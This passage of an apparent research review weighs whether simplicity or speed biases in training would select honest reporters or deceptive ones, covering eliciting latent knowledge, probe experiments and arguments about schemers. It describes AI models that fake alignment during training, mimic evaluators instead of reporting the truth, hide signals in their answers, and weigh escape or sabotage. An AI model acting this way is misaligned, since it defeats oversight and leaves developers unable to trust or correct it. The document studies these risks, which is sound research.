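In the proof, Musat turns a network into a program by listing its non-zero weights. If there are N of them, each takes a fixed number of bits for its value and about log2 N bits for its position, so the program is roughly N × log2 N bits long. To turn a program into a network, Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries in a large matrix, then adds a small circuit that reads the pattern and a fixed interpreter that runs the program. Most of the information in the network is therefore in the positions of the non-zero weights, which is where the logarithm comes from.

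The theorem requires a network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly until it halts, with memory that grows at every step and weights of fixed precision. Ordinary transformers run a fixed number of layers per pass, but a transformer that writes out intermediate reasoning runs in a loop. Musat expects the result to hold for most looped architectures that can simulate a general-purpose computer.

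Convergence to the limit is slow, at least in Musat's construction. For a program of a million bits, the limiting formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the construction uses about 376,000 just to store the program. At a trillion bits, it still uses about twice as many as the formula gives. The reading circuit and interpreter add more. A construction that uses fewer weights may exist, but the form of the theorem also limits its use in alignment arguments. Suppose two models each need about a billion bits, and one needs 50 fewer because it has a simpler goal. An error of one part in a thousand in the theorem's ratio would amount to a million bits, so the theorem can't be used to determine which model has the smaller norm.

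Ordinary training also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The result concerns the smallest norm a suitable network could have, and Musat doesn't analyze training dynamics. For weight decay to compress the data as well as a simplicity prior would in the limit, training must reach the global optimum, and developers must set the strength of weight decay according to the length of the best possible compression, which they don't know in advance.

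A link between norm and K does not imply a link between volume and K either. Musat considered ever-larger looped networks with independently drawn random weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost every network runs forever without producing any output. Musat calls these findings partial, since random networks with large norms might still give a sensible distribution over programs. Earlier experiments on networks without loops gave more support to the idea that random weights produce a simplicity prior.

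#### A training objective that measures description length

Another approach is to build the preference for short descriptions into training. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) studied objectives that add the bits needed to describe a transformer's weights to the bits needed to encode the correct labels using that transformer. A prior sets the description length of the weights, and they proved that there are priors for which the lowest achievable total comes within a constant of the best that any scheme of this kind could achieve, whatever the data set, as the limits on the transformer's depth and memory increase.

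In their construction, learned tokens placed before the input encode a program, and the rest of the weights emulate a Turing machine that runs it. The prior then penalizes the length of the program rather than the size of the network. Shaw and colleagues also proved a version with a smooth prior that can be used with gradient descent, provided that all layers share weights. Without sharing, their bound on the description length grows with the number of layers, for the same reason that the hash needs so many weights in a feedforward network.

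The constant depends on which Turing machine the transformer emulates but not on the data, and it becomes negligible only when the data is complex enough. Shaw and colleagues caution that such guarantees cannot ensure good performance in practice, because real models and data sets are finite and the guarantees apply only to the minimum of the objective.

Their experiment shows how much that last condition matters. The task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They set one transformer's weights by hand to a compact solution and trained others from random starting points.

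| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary prediction loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The compact solution scored clearly better on the objective, but training from random weights ended at a solution that took over 3,000 times as many bits to describe. Ordinary training has even less pressure toward the compact solution, because its objective contains no term for description length. This is a single small task, and a better optimizer might succeed, but it shows that gradient descent can miss a much simpler solution that fits the data perfectly.

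### Whether any of these measures is objective

A defender of the idealization might answer that K is the true standard and that the other measures approximate it imperfectly. Carlsmith calls this view "simplicity realism" and declines to assume it. The objection that every predictor favours short descriptions in some language counts against simplicity realism, and Sterkenburg extends that objection to the claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction. Any prediction method that a computer can run, including a bad one, counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and limit on computation.

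Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example of the difficulty. Consider functions on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. The data shows that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, but x³ - 4x² - 6x + 9 fits just as well. For an input of 0, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 9. Family size does not make the straight line simpler, because its family, ax + b, has 361 members, and so does the cubic's family, x³ - 4x² + ax + b. In a language that gives the shortest descriptions to the second family, the cubic is the simple answer. Most people would call that language contrived, but the data does not rule it out.

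Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity. They propose choosing the language used to measure simplicity based on what information the learner already has. In their version of Solomonoff induction, programs can use a store of existing data and code, so a program is short if it can be put together easily from the store's contents. They prove that another predictor can do much better than this one only if its code contains information about the data being predicted that the store lacks.

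This gives a reason to prefer some languages to others, but it also makes simplicity depend on the learner's situation. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the store might consist of common computing operations for an untrained network. For a pretrained model, it could include the training data or the weights. The same goal could then take many bits to describe at the start of training and very few later. Whether gradient descent follows such a measure is an empirical question, and Ebtekar and colleagues describe only preliminary evidence that it does.

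A more practical reply is that the choice of measure may rarely matter. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2023) compared the probability of Boolean functions in randomly initialized networks with a complexity measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated patterns, and reported that other complexity measures gave similar results. Carlsmith has the impression that different measures often agree, but notes that there could be many explanations for this.

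Agreement among measures that researchers chose for other reasons helps answer the objection that "simple" could mean anything, which would make the claim that networks favour simple functions empty. But it doesn't show that the measures would match K on functions like the hash. A program of some 10,000 bits can generate the hash's outputs for all of the roughly one million 20-bit inputs. A Lempel-Ziv compressor would find almost no pattern in those outputs and would need about a million bits to encode them. Compressors of this kind can rate a function as simple only when its outputs have visible regularities. An experiment that uses one to stand in for K therefore provides little evidence about short programs that run for a long time, which is the kind of program that the arguments about learned search and malign priors depend on.

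## Eliciting knowledge: would a simplicity or speed penalty select the honest reporter?

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, presents a problem that depends almost entirely on inductive bias. It describes a hypothetical building that guards a diamond with cameras and a large array of mechanical defences. The defences are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates them. At the system's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

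Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look fine, but the predictor would very likely need to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations to forecast the footage accurately. Developers could therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on situations people understand well enough to label, and hope it stays accurate elsewhere.

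### Two reporters with the same training loss

Christiano and colleagues made the problem precise by assuming that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with links showing which depend on which, and inference means working out the likely values of the unobserved variables from the observed ones.

The direct translator converts the values that the predictor has inferred into human concepts. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those points for a diamond. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions. It makes the inference a person would make from them, so it gives the answer that a person would believe.

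People answer the training questions correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when tampering is too subtle for people to notice, and nobody can label those cases.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose a training method doesn't favour any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data, the method may produce a simulator of the evaluator, even when every training label is correct. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome. Gradient descent does favour some solutions over others, so its inductive bias could still favour honesty.

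Friedl and colleagues also proved that if the evaluator's labelling mistakes in training are learnable, every optimal agent is the simulator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner trades length against fit, and that people mislabel one example in a thousand in ways that a model of their beliefs predicts exactly. Over a million examples, the direct translator needs about 11,400 extra bits to encode the labels and the simulator needs none, so the translator would lose even if it were 10,000 bits shorter. Most of the arguments below assume perfect labels.

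### Penalizing complexity

The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, along with a procedure for inference. The translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor's model, which sounds shorter. A complexity penalty might therefore select the translator.

Christiano and colleagues answered that the simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's may grow with the predictor. If successive predictors represented a room in terms of rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields, the function that counts the people in the room could become more complicated at each step.

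In this invented example, the simulator takes 100 million bits regardless of the predictor, and the translator takes one bit for every 1,000 bits of the predictor.

| Length of predictor | Length of translator | Length of simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion bits | 10 million bits | 100 million bits | translator |
| 100 billion bits | 100 million bits | 100 million bits | neither |
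| 1 trillion bits | 1 billion bits | 100 million bits | simulator |

An idealized inductor would switch abruptly from the translator to the simulator. If the predictor is only 10,000 bits past the crossover, the translator is 10 bits longer than the simulator and has about a thousandth of its weight. Training a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question would help, because the translator then needs fewer concepts while the simulator may still need the whole human model. If that cuts the translator's length by a factor of 1,000, the crossover moves to 100 trillion bits but does not disappear.

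Whether there is a crossover at all depends on how the two lengths grow. The simulator's length may not be fixed, because developers would give AI assistants to the people who label the data, and these assistants would improve with larger computing budgets. But the assistants could share most of their weights with the predictor, so simulating them would add little length. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, the physics example cannot continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. The counterexample shows that a complexity penalty can fail for a large enough predictor, but does not provide an estimate of how large.

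### Penalizing computation

A penalty on computation looks more promising. The simulator has to run inference in the human model to answer even one simple question, whereas the translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. Looking up results also takes computation, and it takes more as the predictor grows, but the simulator needs much more if inference in the human model is hard.

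Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the translator has to check 10^13 variables at one step each. If the simulator needs 10^9 steps for its inference, a speed penalty favours it by a factor of 10,000. If the simulator needs 2^60 steps, about 10^18, the penalty favours the translator by a factor of about 100,000.

However, the simulator only has to do well on the training questions. Working out what an encrypted message says is extremely hard, but probably neither reporter could do it, so such a question would give the translator no advantage. Developers need questions that take a lot of computation to answer by simulation, that the predictor has already solved, and that people can still label with confidence. Switching to translation must also save more time than any other shortcut the simulator could take. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a data set exists, and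 they thought this approach was much more promising than the ones before it.

They thought exact inference was out of reach because the real world contains exponentially hard inference problems. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, though P versus NP remains open. The new algorithms also count solutions, the kind of calculation that exact inference in a Bayes net requires. However, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (MIT Hardness Group, 2026) notes that for n variables the exponent in the running time is still n^(1-o(1)), so the time grows much faster than any polynomial. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, far more than any computer could store.

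The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. No efficient method is known for exact inference in the worst case, but "exponentially hard" no longer correctly describes problems like 3-SAT. The argument had a larger gap even before the refutation, because worst-case hardness does not show that the questions in a particular training set are hard.

### Penalizing late variables and portable reporters

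Christiano and colleagues next tried a penalty that exploits the order in which the predictor computes things. It counts all the computation that produced the activations a reporter reads, as well as the reporter's own computation. The simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, which rips an hour later. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has inferred whether people will see the rip.

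The speed penalty fails against a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever and then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has represented the tampering, a reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be stolen. It can save time by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. Here it stops early and answers that the diamond is safe. The penalty favours this shortcut if it ever saves computation during training.

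Developers could also penalize a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors for which its answers look plausible. This could favor the direct translator, which depends on how a particular predictor lays out its variables. It might check whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in a predictor with a different layout. The simulator needs only the footage and actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way.

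The simulator can avoid this penalty by memorizing what the real predictor looks like and producing nonsense when connected to any other. Memorizing takes some bits, but not many if the predictor is large yet simple to describe, like a simulation of trillions of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

The last penalty in the series targets inconsistency across inputs. If two situations are nearly identical but tampering is visible in only one, a simulator will report tampering only there, and people might notice the pattern. A reporter could avoid the penalty by working out a false story that is consistent across all the inputs. The effort required depends mostly on the human model, so for a large predictor this might still take less effort than translation. Christiano and colleagues described this counterexample as far from watertight.

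### The circuit distillation prior

Hubinger and a co-author found an even simpler way around the penalty on portable reporters. In practice, that penalty gives a reporter credit according to the size of the smallest predictor it works with. A simulator can earn full credit by measuring the predictor's size and producing nonsense if the predictor is too small, which adds hardly anything to the simulator's description length.

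Their repair, the circuit distillation prior, starts from the number of logic gates in the reporter and requires its answers to pass consistency checks. It then adds the cost of reconstructing the predictor, given only that the reporter answers the training questions correctly when connected to it. Let c be a number of gates, M the predictor, and H the part of M that models people. The translator works only if all of M is in place, so it leaves almost nothing to reconstruct. The simulator uses only H and leaves the rest undetermined. The approximate totals are

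translator: c(translator)

simulator: c(simulator) + c(M) - c(H).

As an invented example, suppose the predictor has 1 billion gates, its model of people 100 million, the translator 1.2 billion and the simulator 500 million. Counting only the reporter's gates favours the simulator by 700 million. Adding the gates needed for reconstruction favours the translator, with a total of 1.2 billion against the simulator's 1.4 billion. If the translator needed 1.5 billion gates, the simulator would be preferred again.

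Memorization no longer helps, because a simulator needs at least one extra gate to check each gate of the predictor, and each check saves only one gate of reconstruction. A test that identified the whole predictor from a small part of it would reduce but not eliminate the translator's advantage. Hubinger and his co-author thought such a test would be hard to construct but could not rule it out.

The prior thus improves on plain circuit size, but it is not guaranteed to select the translator. The proposal also left open how to implement the prior, and gradient descent might not find the reporters that score best on it, just as it missed the compact solution in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment.

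### What the prize counterexamples have in common

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. It sorted the proposals into families and gave counterexamples for each.

Several proposals rewarded reporters for answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a simulator could use the predictor's activations as a random seed and describe one of the many worlds consistent with the footage. Other proposals rewarded answers that help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. The reporter could then pass information to that system in code, through its wording or its answers to questions people cannot check.

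One proposal used the reporter to slightly edit the predictor's state, as if the diamond had been stolen, and checked whether the answers to other questions changed sensibly. A simulator could pass this check by monitoring one fixed part of the state for edits, decoding the supposition from any edit it detects, and answering as a person would under that supposition.

Another approach trains a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors and penalizes only the change from one reporter to the next. For a weak predictor, translation may be the simplest solution, and each later update might require a smaller change than switching to simulation would. This relies on path dependence, which most of the other proposals don't account for. The Alignment Research Center objected that a predictor may suddenly acquire a second way of modelling the world, and that no small update to the reporter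 would then be enough. The reporter might keep translating the old model and simulate people for the new one.

Many of these counterexamples assume that simulating people is much simpler and faster than translating. The simulator can then include the extra machinery needed to evade whatever penalty a proposal adds and still be simpler and faster than the translator. If the assumption is false, an ordinary penalty on length or computation may be enough to select the translator. The counterexamples therefore show that the proposals cannot reliably overcome a strong advantage for simulation, but they are not evidence that real networks have such an advantage.

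### What probes track in real models

Experiments on this question mostly use probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe acts as a very simple reporter. Researchers usually score it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed.

Early results were encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In one task, models given "Bob" prompts accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. They then trained probes only on "Alice" prompts, where the model's output matches the truth. On "Bob" prompts, probes on the middle layers still mostly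 tracked the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training ones.

Results in later layers were less predictable, so Mallen and colleagues recommended using the earliest layer that carries enough information. That rule resembles the penalty on late variables.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that a probe on a late layer can be badly misleading. Models learned to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are identical, so a probe fitted only to those conversations could track either. For one model, such a probe at the final layer scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means its predictions were almost perfectly reversed. Adding rival conversations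 with correct labels to the probe's training data raised the score to 1.000. In the models where the final-layer probe reversed, probes fitted only to ally conversations also scored 1.000 at earlier layers.

The information was therefore available throughout, and the ambiguity was in the training data. Correct labels for the deceptive cases resolved the ambiguity here, but nobody has those labels in the diamond problem. The experiment is also easier than the diamond problem because the prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have been reading a copy of it.

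Neither experiment tests whether a probe tracks human belief. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) come closer in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, and the probes transferred well among them. They then tested the probes on two cases where truth differs from what the user expects. In one, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the user's expectation. The probes scored about 0.55 on these cases. A probe that cleanly tracked either truth or expectation should score near one of the extremes in the second case, so these probes apparently tracked neither cleanly. A probe trained on all the cases together worked on all of them.

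Models appear to represent some human beliefs separately from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people of a given era believed is nearly at right angles to a truth probe. It also cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. A translator and a simulator could thus each have a representation to read, and which one training produces would depend on how it selects between them.

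Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested that choice using methods that have no correct labels for the target task. Some learn from easier labelled tasks and others use no labels. The target task was to pick the correct solution to a maths problem. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, nearly all methods predicted the speaker's leaning better than they predicted whether the statement was accurate, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

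Canavan and colleagues attribute these results to salience, meaning how prominent a feature is in the model's activations. Salience is hard to express as program length or running time, because a linear probe has the same number of weights and takes the same time to run whether it reads truth or a character's opinion. A preference for small weights could explain the pattern, because a probe needs only small weights to read a feature that varies widely across activations. In that case, the outcome depends on how the model already encodes each feature, which the arguments about Bayes nets leave open.

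Training a whole model gives mixed results too. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) described the evaluator in each training prompt, then asked for answers suited to a better evaluator than any in the data. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in 2022 and predicted bad behaviour for evaluators outside the training range. In the experiment, the model judged whether a user's sums were correct, under rewards that partly favoured agreement. It wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time with accurate descriptions, compared with 47.9% without them. Only six of the nine runs learned to follow the description, although they all differed only in random seed. This is evidence that models can sometimes extrapolate past their evaluators' flaws on a task where they already know the answers. It also suggests that a prior over solutions would not be enough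 to predict the result of a single run.

### Verdicts under length, speed and smoothness

If the original arguments are right, a preference for short reporters and a preference for fast ones disagree in only one of four cases.

| Predictor | Inference needed on training questions | Length bias favours | Speed bias favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Easy | translator | translator |
| Small | Hard | translator | translator |
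| Large | Easy | simulator | simulator |
| Large | Hard | simulator | translator |

A bias toward smooth functions favours the translator if similar events produce similar activations. One prize-winning proposal describes a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so the translator's answers barely change, while the simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe". Smoothness therefore favours the translator in this case. But if the predictor stores its beliefs as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while barely changing the activations. The translator's answers must then jump, and a smoothness bias could favour the simulator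 in any row of the table.

The problem was posed for very capable predictors, so it belongs in the lower half of the table, where a pure length bias selects the human simulator. A speed bias selects the honest reporter there only if developers can find training questions that are hard to answer by simulation but that people can still label correctly.

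## Goal selection: are schemers simpler than aligned models?

A direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers to every training question, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias. Hubinger made a similar argument about goals in the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. A schemer can behave exactly like an aligned model throughout training, so that both have the same training loss. Hubinger argued that a bias toward simplicity would then favour the schemer. When asked for numbers afterwards, Hubinger estimated a roughly 90% chance that schemers would eventually appear if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning (training by reward) in complex environments.

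### Three models that behave perfectly in training

The argument assumes training so varied and demanding that no model can do well without fully understanding what its developers want. Hubinger describes three kinds of model that would do equally well under such training, though real training may never be that varied and demanding.

- An internally aligned model has the training objective itself as its goal.
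- A corrigibly aligned model has a goal that points to the objective without spelling it out, such as "do whatever these people want". Hubinger compares it to a duckling, which has no built-in description of its mother and follows the first thing it sees.
- A schemer has some other long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins. It behaves well so that training leaves this goal alone until it can act on it.

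Hubinger borrowed an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible. In it, Jesus shares God's values, Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible turns out to require, and Blaise Pascal obeys it only to avoid hell.

To compare the three, Hubinger divides each model into a world model (its knowledge of how things work), an optimizer that searches for good actions, and a goal:

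K(model) ≈ K(world model) + K(optimizer) + K(goal).

All three classes need the same knowledge and planning ability, so those two terms cancel and only the goal matters. Hubinger then compares the simplest suitable goal in each class, because under a simplicity prior the weight of the simplest member is a fair approximation to the weight of the whole class.

| Model | What its goal has to specify | If the training objective becomes more complex |
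|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | the whole objective | the goal gets longer |
| Corrigibly aligned | the simplest pointer that always picks out the objective | the goal gets longer |
| Schemer | the simplest long-term goal of any kind | no change |

The pointer gets longer because many simple pointers are slightly wrong. "What this person says", "what the person in that chair says" and "what the head of the company says" usually agree, but sufficiently thorough training would include cases where they don't. A schemer avoids this problem because it has a reason to act on whatever it knows about the developers' wishes. So for a complex enough objective, the schemer should have the shortest description.

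A schemer still has to know what the developers want, but Hubinger argues that this knowledge doesn't add to the length of its program because the schemer infers what they want while running. The result is in its activations, and only the weights count toward the program's length.

### Whether the models differ only in their goals

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed model trained by standard methods, but gave the simplicity argument little independent weight. Among other doubts, Carlsmith questions whether the optimizer is the same in all three models. A schemer has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and recognize when it can safely stop. That reasoning might need additional weights.

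If a model has one general-purpose planner, playing along with training is just another plan, so scheming adds almost nothing to the model's description length. If its abilities are instead a collection of specialized habits, a schemer needs extra habits that an aligned model doesn't. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, think the specialized-habits view is closer to the truth. Networks trained end to end on a task usually outperform systems assembled from reusable modules. A planner that could serve any goal would also have to store a lot of information that is useless for its current goal. However, language models already do many different tasks on request, so they must have some machinery that works across goals.

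Belrose and Pope also question whether a system's internal objective would determine its behavior. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible operation plans, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. Searching through more plans would mostly turn up oddities that exploit the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would be unlikely to produce a cunning plot against the hospital's lawyers, even though the planner's goal could be described as avoiding lawsuits. The example applies less well to a model that plans with a detailed understanding of lawsuits, the kind Hubinger assumes.

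Belrose and Pope test the form of the argument with a parody. A network that memorizes its training data can do something very simple on all other inputs, such as always answering 0, whereas a network that generalizes has to behave in complex ways on them. By the reasoning used for schemers, training should therefore tend to produce networks that memorize, but in practice networks usually generalize.

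Under a prior based on description length, the parody fails. A memorizing program has to contain the training answers, which generally makes it much longer than the rule that generates them. A schemer avoids this extra length only if its planner can derive good training behaviour from an unrelated goal without any extra code. The parody therefore leads back to the question of whether the optimizer is the same in all three models.

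### What a goal costs in weights

Suppose that only the goal differs. Carlsmith estimated how much a simpler one could save. A model with a trillion weights appears to represent a very large number of human concepts, including honesty. If it devotes at most 1% of its weights to concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 of them, then each takes at most a million weights on average:

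1% of 10^12 weights / 10^4 concepts = 10^6 weights per concept.

A schemer whose goal took a single weight would thus save at most 999,999 weights, or about a millionth of the model. Carlsmith considered even this estimate too high, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to behave honestly in training. The schemer and the aligned model would both already have the concept in their world models, so they would differ only in how many weights it takes to turn an existing concept into a goal.

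The number of extra weights a model needs to pursue a concept it already represents may have little to do with how complex the concept is. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi probably takes more weights to represent, but it is unclear why a model that represents both would need more weights to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure, since a pointer that amounts to "go for that" is equally short in either case.

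A schemer's goal could be simpler than an aligned model's if models stored their concepts in a numbered list, with simpler concepts first. If pleasure were number 15 and wabi-sabi number 125,355, their addresses would take about 4 and 17 bits. A schemer could use whichever suitable goal has the shortest address, while an aligned model needs one particular entry. Carlsmith thought this was probably the best version of the simplicity argument, although no known mechanism makes networks store concepts this way.

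Carlsmith then estimated the largest plausible difference. With 2^50 concepts (about a million billion), a model could give each one its own 50-bit address, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the simplest suitable goal for a non-schemer has an address of average length, and each bit takes one weight, then a schemer needs at most 50 fewer weights. The difference could be larger if the aligned goal had an unusually long address, so 50 is only a rough limit.

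Hubinger had an answer to this argument, which readers of the talk had also raised. Under a strong simplicity bias, the stored world model might contain little more than the laws of physics, and the model would work out everything else while running. An aligned model would then have no stored concept of honesty to point to, so it would have to spell out its objective in its weights, while a schemer could derive that objective when needed.

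This restores a large gap, but only if the model derives human society from physics every time it runs. An idealized inductor with a simplicity prior can ignore the enormous amount of computation that takes, but a real network cannot. Language models store many facts about people in their weights, so Carlsmith's 50 weights are a more realistic starting point for them than the full length of the objective.

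A model could also aim to get as much reward as possible. Carlsmith treats such models as a separate class, neither schemers nor aligned, but they would behave as well as either in training wherever the rewards match the developers' wishes. Hubinger doubted that this goal is simple, because "reward" could mean the output of a formula or the state of certain transistors, and training could include cases where the two differ. Yet Hubinger and other co-authors had written elsewhere that minimizing the error in predicting the next word is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. Carlsmith could not see why that goal should be much simpler than seeking reward.

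### What fifty bits are worth

Fifty weights are one twenty-billionth of a trillion-weight model, so saving them would make no measurable difference to its performance. But under a 2^(-K) prior, a program that is 50 bits shorter is about 10^15 times as likely. The table shows both calculations for the possible savings, counting one weight per bit.

| Saving from the simpler goal | Share of a trillion-weight model | Odds in favour of the schemer under a 2^(-K) prior |
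|---|---|---|
| 13 bits (pleasure instead of wabi-sabi) | 1 in 77 billion | about 8,000 to 1 |
| 50 bits (the pointer estimate) | 1 in 20 billion | about 10^15 to 1 |
| 1 million bits (the whole concept) | 1 in a million | about 10^301,030 to 1 |

The readings differ because they assume different reasons for a simplicity bias. Carlsmith was most convinced by the reason that unused weights can be used for something else useful. If so, the saving matters only in proportion to the network's size, and 50 weights are negligible.

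In the padding argument, by contrast, each additional bit halves the number of programs that compute a function, however large the network is. The huge odds follow if training draws from the weights that fit the data in proportion to their volume, and a pointer really uses up 50 bits of that volume. Both conditions are claims about real networks that don't follow from the definition of K.

If each extra bit made a model only 1% less likely, instead of half as likely, a model 50 bits shorter would be favored by odds of about 1.65 to 1, which other features of training could easily outweigh. A quantitative argument for schemers therefore has to establish both which model is shorter and how strongly training penalizes each extra bit.

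Carlsmith illustrates the choice between the two approaches with a house buyer who searches hard for the lowest price but also has other, poorly understood preferences. Carlsmith would predict the buyer's choice mainly from price. Similarly, one could predict the result of training by asking which model gets the most reward, and treat simplicity as a minor extra factor. Hubinger replied that ranking models by reward and ranking them by inductive bias are two ways of looking at the same question, provided one gets the constants right. In the 50-bit case, the answer depends almost entirely on those constants.

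Even taken literally, a simplicity prior doesn't determine whether training favors the schemer or the aligned model, because changing the description language can shift the difference in description length between their goals by far more than 50 bits. The odds could be 10^15 to 1 for the schemer in one language and overwhelmingly against it in another.

Hubinger also measured the problem in bits, describing alignment researchers as some number of bits "underwater" without claiming to know how many. If the gap is 10 bits, a modest measure such as training several models and combining them might be enough, but with a gap of 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training altogether. Hubinger guessed that checking a model's written reasoning for signs of scheming would gain only about two bits, because a schemer that keeps its reasoning out of the text is hardly more complex than one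 that doesn't. On this scale, Carlsmith's 50 bits would be a serious but perhaps not insurmountable obstacle.

### A goal unrelated to training

Carlsmith objected that the simplicity argument has an implausible consequence. If training strongly favours simple goals, and the order of learning doesn't matter, the schemer that training selects should have the simplest possible long-term goal. If that goal were "maximize hydrogen", a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up pursuing it, even if hydrogen never came up in training. In most accounts of scheming, however, the goal has some connection to the training tasks.

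A defender could say that concepts that matter in training become simpler for the model to use as goals. But the training objective and the reward matter more in training than almost anything else, so the goals of non-schemers would become simpler too.

The prediction also conflicts with the usual motive for scheming. A schemer behaves well to protect its goal. If training keeps simplifying goals regardless of behaviour, a schemer that cares about gold coins will lose that goal anyway and has less reason to behave well. Hubinger replied that such a model might still behave well because it could be the model that the inductive bias favours. Carlsmith answered that a model able to see that its goal is not the simplest would know that the bias does not favour it.

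The usual explanation for why networks would favour simplicity is that real-world patterns tend to be simple, so learning methods that favour simple patterns predict well. Carlsmith points out that this explanation doesn't extend easily to goals. A simplicity bias can help a model form correct beliefs about planets, but there is no correct goal in the world for it to help the model find.

Hubinger's separate argument for path-dependent training avoids the hydrogen problem, because the schemer keeps a goal it learned early. At first a model learns rough substitutes for the objective, such as going after anything that looks like a gold coin. Perfecting these substitutes brings diminishing returns, so the model gets better at understanding the world, including its own training, before the substitutes become accurate. It then knows more about what the developers want than its goals reflect. Gradient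 descent could correct the goals or build an accurate pointer, but Hubinger expected both to take many small changes. Gradient descent could also extend the existing goals into the long term, and the model's ordinary planning would then lead it to behave well immediately. After that, the content of the goal no longer affects the loss, so training does little to change it. One reader objected that extending a goal into the long term may be harder than it sounds, for example when the goal is to finish a single task on time.

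### What scheming costs at run time

Hubinger agreed that a penalty on computation would count against schemers, because a schemer has to work out why it should do the task before starting, while an aligned model can start at once. Carlsmith adds that a schemer needs extra computation to check, perhaps repeatedly, whether an apparent chance to escape or take over is real or a trap, and to avoid getting caught if it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime. The checking could take a lot of thought if developers set good traps.

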